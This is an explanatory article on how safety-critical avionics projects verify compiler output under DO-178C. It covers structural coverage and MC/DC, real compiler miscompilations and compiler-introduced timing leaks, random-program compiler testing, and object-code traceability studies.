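# Reviewing compiler output and model-written code in safety-critical software

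## How programs become machine code, and what flight software must show

Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C or Ada. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into object code, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Assembly is a readable form of the same instructions. Most programmers never look at the object code or the assembly. They trust the compiler, test the running program, and search the source code when something breaks.

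Companies that build flight controls or nuclear protection systems check compiler output, or at least samples of it, while nearly everyone else manages without doing so. Their reason for checking now matters outside those industries because large language models write a good deal of source code, and some people argue that nobody needs to read it, just as nobody reads compiler output. Whether that reason applies to model-written code depends on what can go wrong between an engineer's intention and the instructions in an aircraft's computer.

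### From requirement to executable

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for avionics engineers, gives the example of a function that turns an output on when altitude is greater than 2500. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides software work into five processes, each with its own product. The table applies these processes to the altitude function, assuming that the unit is feet and the output lights a warning. The errors in the table are invented.

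| Product | Who or what makes it | The altitude warning at this stage | An error that could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | An engineer, from the needs of the whole system | "Warn the crew above 2,500 feet" | The system needed height above the ground, not above sea level |
| Low-level requirement and design | A software designer | "Set Warning true when Altitude is greater than 2500, otherwise false" | The designer forgets the case of a failed sensor |
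| Source code | A programmer, a code generator or a language model | `Warning := Altitude > 2500;` | 250 instead of 2500 |
| Object code | A compiler | A comparison and some jumps | The wrong kind of comparison |
| Executable | A linker, which joins the compiled pieces | The same instructions at fixed addresses, beside library code | An outdated copy of one piece |

The fourth row is the one that most programmers never see. For a PowerPC processor, a compiler might turn the source line into this:

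```
    cmpwi  r3, 2500    compare altitude (in register 3) with 2500
    ble    L1          if it is less or equal, jump to L1
    li     r4, 1       otherwise put 1 (true) in register 4
    b      L2          and skip the next instruction
L1: li     r4, 0       put 0 (false) in register 4
L2: ...
```

Even in this small translation, the compiler makes choices that the programmer didn't specify. For example, it adds two jumps that aren't in the source line. A similar instruction, `cmplwi`, makes the same comparison but treats every number as positive. If a faulty compiler picked it, the warning would work until the aircraft landed at an airfield below sea level, where an altitude of −10 would be treated as more than four billion. Engineers call this kind of fault a miscompilation, and nobody could find it by reading the source, because the source is correct.

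Errors in the top rows are more common, however. Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016), in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, another study for the FAA, report that people make most software mistakes while working out the requirements, and that these mistakes are more likely to affect safety than errors in design or coding. They cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who pointed out in 2013 that every commercial avionics software incident reported until then came from incorrect requirements for components, which the components met. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that since 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Checks on source and object code therefore cover steps with an excellent safety record, but the record alone doesn't show how much the checks contributed to it.

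It also matters whether a person or a tool performs a given step. A programmer who turns the altitude requirement into source code may notice that it doesn't cover a failed sensor, but a compiler has no way to flag that gap. Heimdahl and colleagues call the checking people do along the way "collateral validation and verification" and warn that automation may reduce it, with effects that nobody has studied well.

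### What DO-178C requires

Aviation authorities judge the software in civil aircraft mainly by DO-178C, guidance that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished in 2011. EUROCAE publishes the identical text as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. The 2011 version updates the 1992 one, DO-178B, without rewriting it, so most explanations of the older text still hold. Using DO-178C is optional in principle, because the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. But a company that chooses it should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

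An objective is something the company must show, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C also describes activities that would satisfy each objective, but Holloway and Graydon point out that a company may propose different ones. They tried to write out the guidance as an explicit argument for safety, and found that the guidance seldom explains why a given set of objectives is enough.

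A separate safety assessment sets the level, based on what the software's worst failure could do to the aircraft. The counts of objectives below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, and the example systems come from *What is DO-178B?* by AdaCore, a compiler company.

| Level | Worst failure | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 |
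| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Fuel management | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | Communication between pilots and air traffic control | 62 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 26 |

There is also a Level E, for software with no effect on safety, and it carries no objectives.

The levels differ in how deeply the software must be examined. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, Level D requires sound high-level requirements and an executable that meets them, but it has no objectives for the source code. So even certified aircraft contain software whose source nobody has to review for certification. Level C adds low-level requirements and checks on the source. Level B mostly adds stricter test coverage and more independence. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's 69. Rapita Systems' summary indicates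 that these are a still stricter coverage measure, called MC/DC, and a check on how the binary corresponds to the source, which is where the rules begin to address compiler output.

Independence means that somebody other than the author of an item verifies it. Ansys, an engineering software company, counts 30 objectives that need independence at Level A, 18 at Level B and 5 at Level C. Rapita Systems counts 33, 21 and 8. Both counts rise by 13 from Level C to Level B. In Holloway and Graydon's list, those 13 are ten checks on requirements, algorithms, source code, data files and the executable, plus three coverage analyses.

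DO-178C also requires traceability, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. The links are rarely one to one. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, whose company verifies avionics software, describes high-level requirements that several low-level ones implement together, and low-level ones that support several high-level ones. His engineers attach a written explanation wherever a link is not obvious, because auditors kept asking about such links.

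According to Moy and Ledinot, projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

### Review, analysis, testing and proof

"Verification" covers several kinds of work that give different kinds of assurance. In a review, a person reads a product and judges it against what it should comply with. For example, an engineer might check the line `Altitude > 2500` against its requirement. An analysis is an examination that should give the same answer whoever performs it. Airbus, for instance, uses tools to compute the longest time an executable can take and the most stack memory it can use. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A proof establishes mathematically that a property holds for every input its assumptions allow.

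In the scheme that Moy and Ledinot describe, people review the requirements, the source code and the products in between, and they test the executable against both levels of requirements. The compiler turns the source code they review into the executable they test. Testing exercises the compiler's output, but only on the inputs that somebody chose.

Those inputs must come from the requirements. If the programmer typed 250 instead of 2500, a tester who derived tests from the code would confirm that the warning comes on just above 250 feet, and the program would pass. Such tests would also miss a requirement that the programmer never implemented, because there would be no code to derive a test from. Romanski therefore warns against tools that generate tests from code, and considers the practice a violation of DO-178C.

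The choice of test values also matters. Hayhurst and colleagues try the altitude function at 25 and 32,000 and get the correct outputs, false and then true. But a program with its threshold at 20,000 would produce the same outputs. Values of 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 are much better because they show exactly where the output changes.

A proof could cover every altitude. Since the 2011 revision, a supplement called DO-333 has let proof replace some tests. Airbus had already done this with the authorities' agreement, and used proofs in place of some tests of individual functions on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write a function's requirement in formal logic and give it to a proof tool along with the C source. The result depends on assumptions that somebody has to justify, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. The proof also covers only the source, so Airbus analyses the object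 code separately to check that the proven properties still hold after compilation.

### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage helps testers judge whether they have tested enough by measuring how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercised. It also helps expose code that no requirement explains, since those tests may never run it. When coverage analysis finds code the tests didn't run, engineers look for the cause instead of simply writing a test to run it. The cause might be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

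The weakest measure in DO-178C is statement coverage, which means that every statement runs at least once. Levels A to C require it. The stronger measures concern conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression without logical operators, such as `Altitude > 2500`. A decision is a whole logical expression, which may combine several conditions. If the warning should also light when the pilot presses a test button, the decision is "A or B", where A is the altitude condition and B is true when the button is pressed.

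| Test | A (altitude above 2500) | B (button pressed) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | off |
| 2 | true | false | on |
| 3 | false | true | on |

Levels A and B require decision coverage, which means the tests must make each decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve that, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the button.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap at Level A. In addition to achieving decision coverage, the tests must give each condition both values and show that each condition can independently change the outcome. Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and only B changes between tests 1 and 3. The warning changes in both cases, so the three tests together satisfy MC/DC.

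MC/DC does not require the fourth combination, in which both conditions are true. But if the programmer had written "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one condition is true, instead of "or", the other three tests would still pass. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only the fourth test distinguishes the two operators.

MC/DC allows such gaps because testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A decision with *n* independent inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions that large are rare. A 1995 sample of Level A software from five airborne units contained about 20,000 logical expressions, of which about four fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

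None of these measures shows that the code is correct. The tests at 25 and 32,000 feet give the altitude comparison full MC/DC but would miss a badly wrong threshold.

### Why source coverage leaves the machine code uncertain

Companies are usually allowed to measure coverage on the source code, even at Level A. But one source statement can become many instructions, including branches that don't appear in the source. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing expert Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement in a logic-heavy program might cover 75 percent or less of the statements in the object code.

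LDRA, another vendor of testing tools, works through a small example in *The significance of Object Code Verification*. A C function takes two numbers and repeats a loop while the first is below 1 or the second is above 1, raising the first and lowering the second on each pass. A single call, with 0 and 3, gives 100 percent coverage of the source. When the function was compiled with optimization off, the object code contained branches that this call did not exercise, and LDRA needed three more calls to reach them. These same four calls would be needed if the compiler had written the loop's test twice, once before the first pass and once at the end of each pass. The C and C++ standards permit such rearrangement as long as the program's observable behavior stays the same.

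One response is to measure coverage on the machine code instead. Romanski's company does this for Level A, on the complete program that will fly, to find any compiler-inserted instructions that no test has run. Source coverage is still not redundant. Chilenski and Kurtz found that taking every object-code branch both ways is not generally equivalent to MC/DC on the source, because it may not show that each condition acts independently.

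They also listed all 32 ways in which a function can be present in or missing from the high-level requirements, design, source code, object code and executable. Thirty of these signal a possible error. Measuring coverage on the source code had an advantage in four of those 30, on the object code in another four, and on the executable in four more. In the other 18, no level had an advantage.

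## How compilers produce wrong code, and how often

The faulty altitude comparison above is an invented example, but real compilers have made very similar mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give this one:

```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it should return 0, for false. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1. The eight bits that store 255 also represent −1 in a signed variable, and 1 is greater than −1. (GCC and Clang, which is built on a framework called LLVM, are the two most widely used free C compilers.)

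Surprising object code is not always a miscompilation, however. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, offer a simple test. For a source program P and an input x, let P(x) be the set of results that the language allows, and let T(x) be the set of results that the compiled program can produce. The compilation is correct for that input if

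T(x) ⊆ P(x)

The machine code may only do what the source permits. P(x) can contain several results because C leaves some choices to the compiler. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of adding the results of two functions, one of which prints "f" and the other "g". C doesn't fix which function runs first, so the compiler can choose whether the program prints "fg" or "gf".

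This definition covers the Ubuntu bug, where the result was outside P(x). It doesn't cover programs that break the rules of C, because the language then allows any result. It also doesn't cover properties other than the result, such as running time. Engineers have to deal with all of these, with different checks for each.

### A compiler bug: the watchdog that nobody resets

Safety-critical equipment often has a watchdog timer, which restarts the system if the software stops resetting it. Eide and Regehr (2008), in *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It*, use this code to reset one:

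```
extern volatile int WATCHDOG;

void reset_watchdog() {
    WATCHDOG = WATCHDOG;    /* read the register, then write it back */
}
```

If `WATCHDOG` were an ordinary variable, a compiler could delete the line, since copying a value onto itself changes nothing. But `WATCHDOG` is declared `volatile`, which means that reading or writing it may have an effect, as with a hardware register, so the machine code must perform every read and write in the source. The latest GCC for the MSP430, a small microcontroller, instead reduced the whole function to `ret`, the instruction that returns to the caller. With that code, the timer would keep running out and the equipment would keep restarting.

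Eide and Regehr found faults in the handling of `volatile` in all 13 compilers they tested. When they ran 250,000 random programs through nine of them, the share with wrong accesses ranged from 0.037 percent for one version of GCC to 18.7 percent for a compiler that combined GCC and LLVM. Moving each access into a small helper function fixed 96 percent of the errors, because compilers handle function calls more reliably. But in some larger sensor-network applications, the helpers kept the processor active for 70 to 80 percent longer. Regehr wrote in *Volatile Bugs, Three Years Later* (2011) that it wasn't clear that compilers had improved much, although he hadn't measured it.

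### Undefined behavior: the check that GCC removed

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, which means that it places no requirements on what happens. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the 1999 standard, including overflowing a signed integer and reading through a null pointer. Compilers produce faster code by optimizing as if these things never happen.

In 2009, this freedom opened a security hole in the Linux kernel. The code contained these lines:

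```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;    /* read through the pointer tun */
...
if (!tun)                     /* stop if tun is null */
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line dereferenced `tun` before the code checked whether it was null. That line has a defined meaning only if `tun` is not null, so GCC could treat the later check as redundant and delete it. According to Canonical's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), local users could exploit the flaw to gain privileges unless the kernel had been compiled with the GCC option that keeps such checks.

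Readers commenting on an account of the flaw by SANS, a security training organization, disagreed about whether to blame the compiler or the code. By the definition above, GCC did nothing wrong. The mistake is in the source, where a reviewer or a tool could find it, so this case is easier to deal with than the watchdog. But people do overlook such mistakes. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that searches for code that a compiler may discard because of undefined behavior. The tool found such code in systems including the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, and it uncovered 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

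### Correct results at the wrong speed

Cryptographers often write code that runs the same instructions whatever the secret data is, because an attacker might otherwise learn the secret by measuring how long the program takes. The reference code for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was formerly called Kyber, does this in a loop. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer with the username jschanck, in *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*, quotes the loop. In simplified form, each pass does this:

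```
bit = (secret >> j) & 1;
mask = -bit;
out[j] = mask & CONSTANT;
```

The first line picks out one secret bit, and the second turns it into a row of ones or a row of zeros. The third line uses that row to store either a constant or zero, without a branch. Clang turned this into the equivalent of:

```
if (bit == 1)
    out[j] = CONSTANT;
else
    out[j] = 0;
```

Both versions store the same numbers, so this is a correct translation of the C, but the path through the program now depends on the secret bit. Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that Clang versions 15 to 18 introduced this dependence with several common settings. He recovered a secret key in about ten minutes by timing the program on his laptop.

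A reviewer could not have found this leak by reading the source. In the discussion of Purnal's report, Michael Scott gave another example, a routine that chooses between two values without branching. Clang compiled it to a single conditional move on x86-64 but added a branch on RISC-V, which lacked that instruction. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein argued that writing assembly by hand was the most convincing defense, and that programmers who write portable C should analyze the binary with automated tools. By the end of June 2024, he had a system running such checks on 1,307 cryptographic implementations.

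Flight software has a similar problem with deadlines, because programmers cannot specify in C how long a function may take. The tools that compute a program's longest running time therefore work on the executable.

### Finding miscompilations with random programs

To recognize a miscompilation, a tester has to know what the program should have done. Working that out by hand limits the number of tests, so Yang and colleagues compared compilers with each other instead. They wrote a program called Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it in a process known as differential testing:

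1. Csmith builds a program piece by piece. At each point it makes a random choice among the constructs that C allows there, such as a loop or an assignment, and picks variables or functions to go in it.
2. It checks each new piece for undefined behavior and for dependence on choices that C leaves open. For example, it discards `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because C doesn't fix which part runs first. Where it can't settle the matter in advance, it adds a check to the generated program, such as one that keeps arithmetic from overflowing.
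3. The finished program combines the final values of its global variables into a checksum and prints it.
4. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, it is probably at fault.
5. Someone cuts the program down to a few lines that still go wrong, and reports them to the compiler's developers.

The second step is essential because correct compilers may produce different results for a program with undefined behavior. The voting could also fail if most compilers produced the same wrong result, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers do so.

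"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs, at an estimated cost of under $1,000 each. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, including several compilers routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. Of the bugs found, 29 of the 79 in GCC and 66 of the 202 in LLVM produced wrong code, and the rest were crashes.

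The most common cause was a faulty check on whether an optimization was safe. For example, a compiler can simplify "x equals 2 or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 2 is less than 5. One version of LLVM wrongly simplified "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which lost the case where x is 0. Its safety check compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, so it treated −3 as a very large number.

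Yang and colleagues also compiled a million random programs, generated by Csmith, with 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM. The rate of wrong results ranged from 0.005 to 0.043 percent for GCC, and from 0.0002 to 7.5 percent for LLVM. These rates don't apply to ordinary software, because Csmith is designed to combine features in ways that programmers seldom do. A single bug can also cause many of the failures.

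Structural coverage was a poor indicator of the bugs that Csmith found and GCC's own test suite had missed. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to that suite raised its line coverage only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, for about six years of processor time and found none of the optimization bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. Csmith did find six wrong-code bugs, all in a part at the front of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, but the assembler, a separate program, caught the resulting errors.

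### What newer tests have found

This kind of testing still finds new bugs after years of use. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes LegoFuzz, a testing tool that uses language models. One of the miscompilations it found in GCC came from code that dated from 2006 or earlier, so the bug had gone unnoticed through nearly two decades of use and testing. No earlier tool based on language models had found a miscompilation in GCC or LLVM. Some newer tools of this type, such as the one in *FunFuzz* (2026), look for crashes, which are easier to recognize because the tester doesn't need to know what the compiled program should output.

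Established tests can miss bugs in new parts of a compiler. *RVISmith* (2025) examined functions that give C programmers direct access to the vector instructions of RISC-V processors. Its tool found 13 new bugs in three compilers, and five of the bugs produced wrong results. Csmith, an established testing tool, found none in a one-week comparison.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines reported compiler bugs because they threaten zkVMs, which run a compiled program and produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. A miscompiled program could therefore come with a valid proof of the wrong computation. The study collected 28 candidate miscompilations reported on the Rust compiler's bug tracker between July 2022 and February 2026, and many more from LLVM's tracker, including 119 labelled as miscompilations.

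### How often known bugs change real programs

Bug counts don't show how much harm the bugs do. Some compiler developers and users doubt that bugs found with random programs ever matter in practice, while others think any miscompilation could eventually cause serious harm. Marcozzi and colleagues investigated how much such bugs matter, using 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. The researchers compiled 309 Debian Linux packages, totalling more than ten million lines of code.

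For each bug, they modified the compiler to print a warning when it reached the faulty code and when the conditions for an error might hold. They then built every package with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix, and compared the two binaries. Where the binaries differed, they ran the package's own tests on both.

| How the bug came to light | Bugs | Builds | Reached faulty code | May have triggered error | Binary changed | Test failures |
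|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 27 | 8,284 | 70% | 28% | 6% | 1 |
| Users' own programs | 10 | 3,070 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 1 |
| Alive, a tool that proves optimizations correct | 8 | 2,472 | 43% | 13% | 7% | 0 |

Of the 45 bugs, 16 changed at least one binary, and two caused a test to fail. One of the failures was in LevelDB, a database program. The compiler miscalculated how long a piece of memory would stay in use, so LevelDB overwrote part of a file name and tried to write to a directory instead of a file.

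Most changes were harmless. For example, one bug could leave a processor register off by one at the end of a function, but the program never used that value again. Bugs that users had encountered in their own programs were no more likely to affect other software than bugs found with random programs. The severity labels on LLVM's bug tracker were also poor predictors of the bugs' effect.

Marcozzi and colleagues could measure test coverage reliably in 39 of the packages, where the tests ran a median of 47 percent of the statements. Because this coverage was low, they repeated the experiment on SQLite, a database whose tests run more than 98 percent of its statements. One bug caused a failure there, and it had affected the test code rather than the database itself.

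An attacker can also write source code that deliberately triggers a compiler bug ordinary programs almost never encounter. Marcozzi and colleagues mention a demonstration by Bauer and others, who used a known LLVM miscompilation to build a backdoor into a program. That bug was among the 45, and it hadn't changed the binary of any of the 309 packages.

None of these studies reports an accident traced to a miscompilation. Eide and Regehr mention nuclear control rods and missile launches only as hypothetical examples. Moy and Ledinot found that nobody had attributed a death in aviation to software that failed to meet its requirements, which is also reassuring because miscompiled software could fail in that way. But Leroy and colleagues point out that miscompilations can be hard to isolate once software is in use, so some may have been mistaken for ordinary bugs.

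### Why a low rate is not enough for Level A

For most software, this is a good reason not to review compiler output. Programmers' own mistakes cause far more problems, ordinary tests already run the compiled program, and a company can usually release a fix for a bug found later. Marcozzi and colleagues conclude that bugs in a mature compiler are unlikely to make such software much less reliable.

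A Level A project is responsible for one particular executable, and an average over other programs is weak evidence about it. Marcozzi and colleagues compiled for ordinary x86 computers and excluded bugs that appear only on uncommon processors or with unusual settings, but embedded software often uses both. Yang and colleagues warn that developers of embedded systems and people who generate code automatically can run into compiler bugs quite often, because compilers' standard tests rarely cover such code.

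Unlike a worn-out part, which fails at random, a miscompilation causes the same error whenever the triggering inputs occur, in every aircraft that carries the software. Computers that back each other up could all fail together if they run the same executable. Reviewing the source code or proving it correct gives no protection against a miscompilation.

Projects at Level A have often switched compiler optimization off, according to Leroy and colleagues. This removes many opportunities for error, but not all. The Ubuntu compiler miscompiled the comparison at every optimization setting, and Yang and colleagues found 11 other wrong-code bugs, two in GCC and nine in LLVM, that appeared with optimization off. Switching optimization off also makes programs slower. On PowerPC and ARM processors, CompCert's optimized code ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code.

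Leroy and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that sells CompCert, argue that projects using a conventional compiler must address the remaining risk with more testing and more review of the generated assembly.

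## Reading the machine code and tracing it to the source

One of the two objectives that separate Level A from Level B covers code that the compiler added. It is objective 9 in Table A-7, DO-178C's table of testing objectives, and paragraph 6.4.4.2b explains it. If a compiler, linker or other tool generates code that nobody can trace directly to a source statement, the company should verify that this code is correct. A note describes such code as introducing "branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent" in the source. The note's example is an array-bound check. An Ada program must not read the eleventh element of a ten-element array, so before each access the compiler can insert a comparison and a branch that the programmer did not write.

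In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from LDRA, Morton points out that the 1992 text already contained this duty, but only in the body, not in the summary tables. Engineers called it the "hidden objective", and some companies resisted it. The 2011 revision listed it in the tables as an objective.

### What the rule does not demand

The company has to find out what code its compiler adds and verify those additions by review, analysis or test, but nobody has to read every instruction. Morton explains that for an array-bound check, an engineer would confirm that the inserted code compares the right variable with the right limits. The tests don't have to trigger the check, and it would be better if they couldn't, because that would mean the design never goes outside the array.

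The rule doesn't require a special compiler either. Drone manufacturers worried that they would have to buy expensive certified compilers, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, responded in *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019). Many companies have used GCC successfully at Level A. The compiler becomes acceptable once the company has met all the verification objectives, but only for that one product. Any compiler-supplied library code that ends up in the aircraft has to meet the same objectives as the rest of the software.

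A companion document to DO-178C describes two ways to find the untraceable code. A company can examine the whole program, or it can write short samples of every kind of statement the program uses, compile them and study the result. Most companies use samples, according to Morton. They should agree on the choice of samples with the certification authority and also check the link map, a list of everything the linker put into the executable, for unexpected library code.

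For years, the most detailed advice on this work was CAST-12, a 2002 paper by the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators. It allowed engineers to review the complete program manually, using assembly listings in place of the object code, which is much harder to read. The authority would then examine the results and some of the code to judge whether the engineers had done the review properly. LDRA notes that the paper also explained how to save time by using a sample application built from typical constructs.

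CAST-12 is no longer publicly available. According to the FAA's web page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the team has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its papers, which were never official policy or guidance. Companies have therefore lost an explanation of the objective, which still applies.

### A 545-page study of one compiler

AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) shows how much work the sampling method can take. AdaCore followed CAST-12 and examined one version of its own Ada compiler, producing code for one kind of PowerPC processor. Its engineers began by fixing everything that could change the compiler's output:

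| What they fixed | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | GNAT Pro High-Integrity Edition 7.4.3 | The results hold for this version only |
| Optimization | Level 1 | Removes redundant code |
| Ada's built-in checks | Off | The compiler adds no array-bound checks |
| Run-time library | A minimal one called Zero Footprint | Rules out some language features |
| Standard libraries | Not linked automatically | The project decides which library code flies |

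The third setting removes run-time array bounds checks, which DO-178C gives as an example of untraceable code. This makes the object code easier to trace, but the project then has to show in some other way that the program never reads or writes outside an array. The study also uses some optimization, which many Level A projects avoid.

The engineers then went through the Ada reference manual section by section and wrote a sample for each feature that the settings allowed. They compiled each sample and compared the assembly with the source, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls to outside routines. They counted object code as directly traceable if coverage measured on the source was enough to judge how well the tests had covered the object code. By this definition, the jumps in the altitude example are traceable, because decision coverage requires the tests to take both paths.

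Some of the calls found in the machine code were to routines that copy, compare or fill blocks of memory. For example, the compiler may turn a simple assignment between two large records into a call to `memcpy`, a C library function that appears nowhere in the source. AdaCore lists these routines in an appendix, because a project that uses them needs certification evidence for them too.

When the engineers found untraceable code, they treated it as a small, separate piece of software. They wrote requirements for it, derived tests from the requirements, and ran the tests on an emulator that recorded which instructions executed. Someone then checked by hand that every added instruction made sense and corresponded to one of the tests.

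The study contains 344 samples, and the untraceable code in them led to 48 of these extra verifications. AdaCore found no errors.

### An example: a shift with a hidden branch

One of the 48 concerns `Shift_Left`, an Ada function that moves the bits of a number to the left. Each step doubles the number, so shifting 5 by one place gives 10. AdaCore's test function works on eight-bit numbers, and its body is a single statement:

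```
return Mod8 (Shift_Left (Interfaces.Unsigned_8 (Value), Amount));
```

There is no `if` here and no comparison. But the compiler produced this, with the value in register 3 and the amount in register 4:

```
    cmpwi   r4, 7         compare the amount with 7
    bgt     L1            if it is greater, jump to L1
    slw     r3, r3, r4    otherwise shift the value left by the amount
    clrlwi  r3, r3, 24    keep only the lowest eight bits
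    blr                   return the result
L1: li      r3, 0         put 0 in register 3
    blr                   return that instead
```

The first two instructions handle a special case. Shifting an eight-bit number by eight or more places shifts out all its bits, so the result should be 0. The PowerPC instruction `slw` can't be relied on for this because it uses only the lowest six bits of the shift amount, so it would treat a shift by 64 as a shift by 0 and return the number unchanged.

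A single call that shifts 5 by one place covers the whole source statement but runs only the first five instructions. Source coverage would not show that the last two are untested.

AdaCore wrote two requirements for the function, one for shift amounts up to 7 and one for larger amounts. For the first, the tests shifted 5 by one place, 7 by two and 1 by seven, and got 10, 28 and 128. For the second, they shifted 123 by eight places and 1 by ten, and got 0 both times. Together, the tests ran all seven instructions.

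This is thorough by the usual standards, but the tests for large shift amounts are weaker than they look. If the compiler had left out the branch, shifting by eight or ten places would still have given 0, because the fourth instruction discards everything above the lowest eight bits. Only a shift of 64 or more could have given a wrong answer. The test results alone would not show that the branch exists and that the tests took it, but the coverage record does.

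### The same operator with and without added code

The compiler may add code for some number types but not others. Ada's `rem` operator gives the remainder of a division. For ordinary signed integers, the compiler added a branch that returns 0 when the divisor is −1. Without it, dividing the most negative integer by −1 would overflow, since the result is one larger than the largest positive integer. When AdaCore's engineers used types that exclude negative values, the branch disappeared and the code became directly traceable. A sample that used only such types would have missed the branch.

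The related `mod` operator needed four conditional branches, and it shows that the people doing this work can make mistakes too. For a dividend x that isn't negative and a divisor y below −1, AdaCore's engineers wrote this requirement:

x mod y = y − (x mod −y)

For 83 and −13, the formula gives −13 − 5 = −18, which is impossible because a remainder can't be larger in magnitude than the divisor. The minus sign before the bracket should be a plus, which gives the correct answer, −8. The test expected −8 and the compiled code returned it, so the test passed. AdaCore then recorded that the code corresponded to its requirements. The object code and the test were right, but the requirement that people had written to check them was wrong. AdaCore published the document as a technical example and warns against using it as it stands to certify a critical system.

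### Measuring coverage on the object code instead

Romanski's company looks for added instructions by measuring coverage on the object code of the finished program. Morton recommends this instead of sampling, with a tool that displays source and object code side by side. LDRA sells such a tool. European space projects have a similar rule, which a contributor quotes in *Traceability from specification to source code?*, a discussion on the RTEMS operating system's mailing list. If a supplier can't verify the link between source and object code, for example because of optimization, it must also analyze coverage on the object code.

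A small example shows how object-code coverage can fall short of MC/DC on the source. Suppose the altitude warning should now light when the aircraft is above 2,500 feet (A) and the cabin pressure is low (B), or when the pilot presses the test button (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C".

Compilers often use short-circuit evaluation for such decisions, so the program stops evaluating conditions once the result is certain. If A is false, "A and B" can't be true, so the program skips B and goes straight to C. If A and B are both true, it doesn't evaluate C.

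| Test | A (altitude above 2500) | B (pressure low) | C (button pressed) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | skipped | on |
| 2 | false | skipped | true | on |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | false | skipped | false | off |

Tests 1 to 3 take every branch both ways, because each of the three conditions is true at least once and false at least once. A tool that measures branch coverage on the object code would report 100 percent.

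However, these tests don't show that the altitude matters. A is true in test 1 and false in test 2, but the warning is on in both because someone pressed the button in test 2. Test 4 is needed to show A's effect. With the button untouched, the warning is on when A and B are true and off when A is false. MC/DC therefore requires all four tests.

If the programmer had forgotten the altitude and written "B or C", the program would still pass tests 1 to 3. The missing test, test 4, would expose the mistake, as long as the tester set the pressure to low.

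### How much the difference matters

The example comes from Chilenski and Kurtz, whose study for the FAA also measured how often the difference leaves a mistake undetected. They took every decision they could build from three conditions with "and", "or" and "not", 128 in all, and planted seven faults in each, one at a time. They swapped "and" with "or", negated a condition or a larger part of the expression, or moved the parentheses. Then they generated every set of four different tests that satisfied MC/DC, and every set of four that satisfied branch coverage on the object code, and counted the faults each set detected.

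The MC/DC sets detected every fault. The branch-coverage sets detected 96 percent of the faults, and about a quarter of these sets missed at least one fault. With four conditions, branch coverage detected 93 percent. For "(A and B) or C", 12 sets of four tests satisfied MC/DC and 32 satisfied branch coverage. Of those 32 sets, 11 missed at least one fault.

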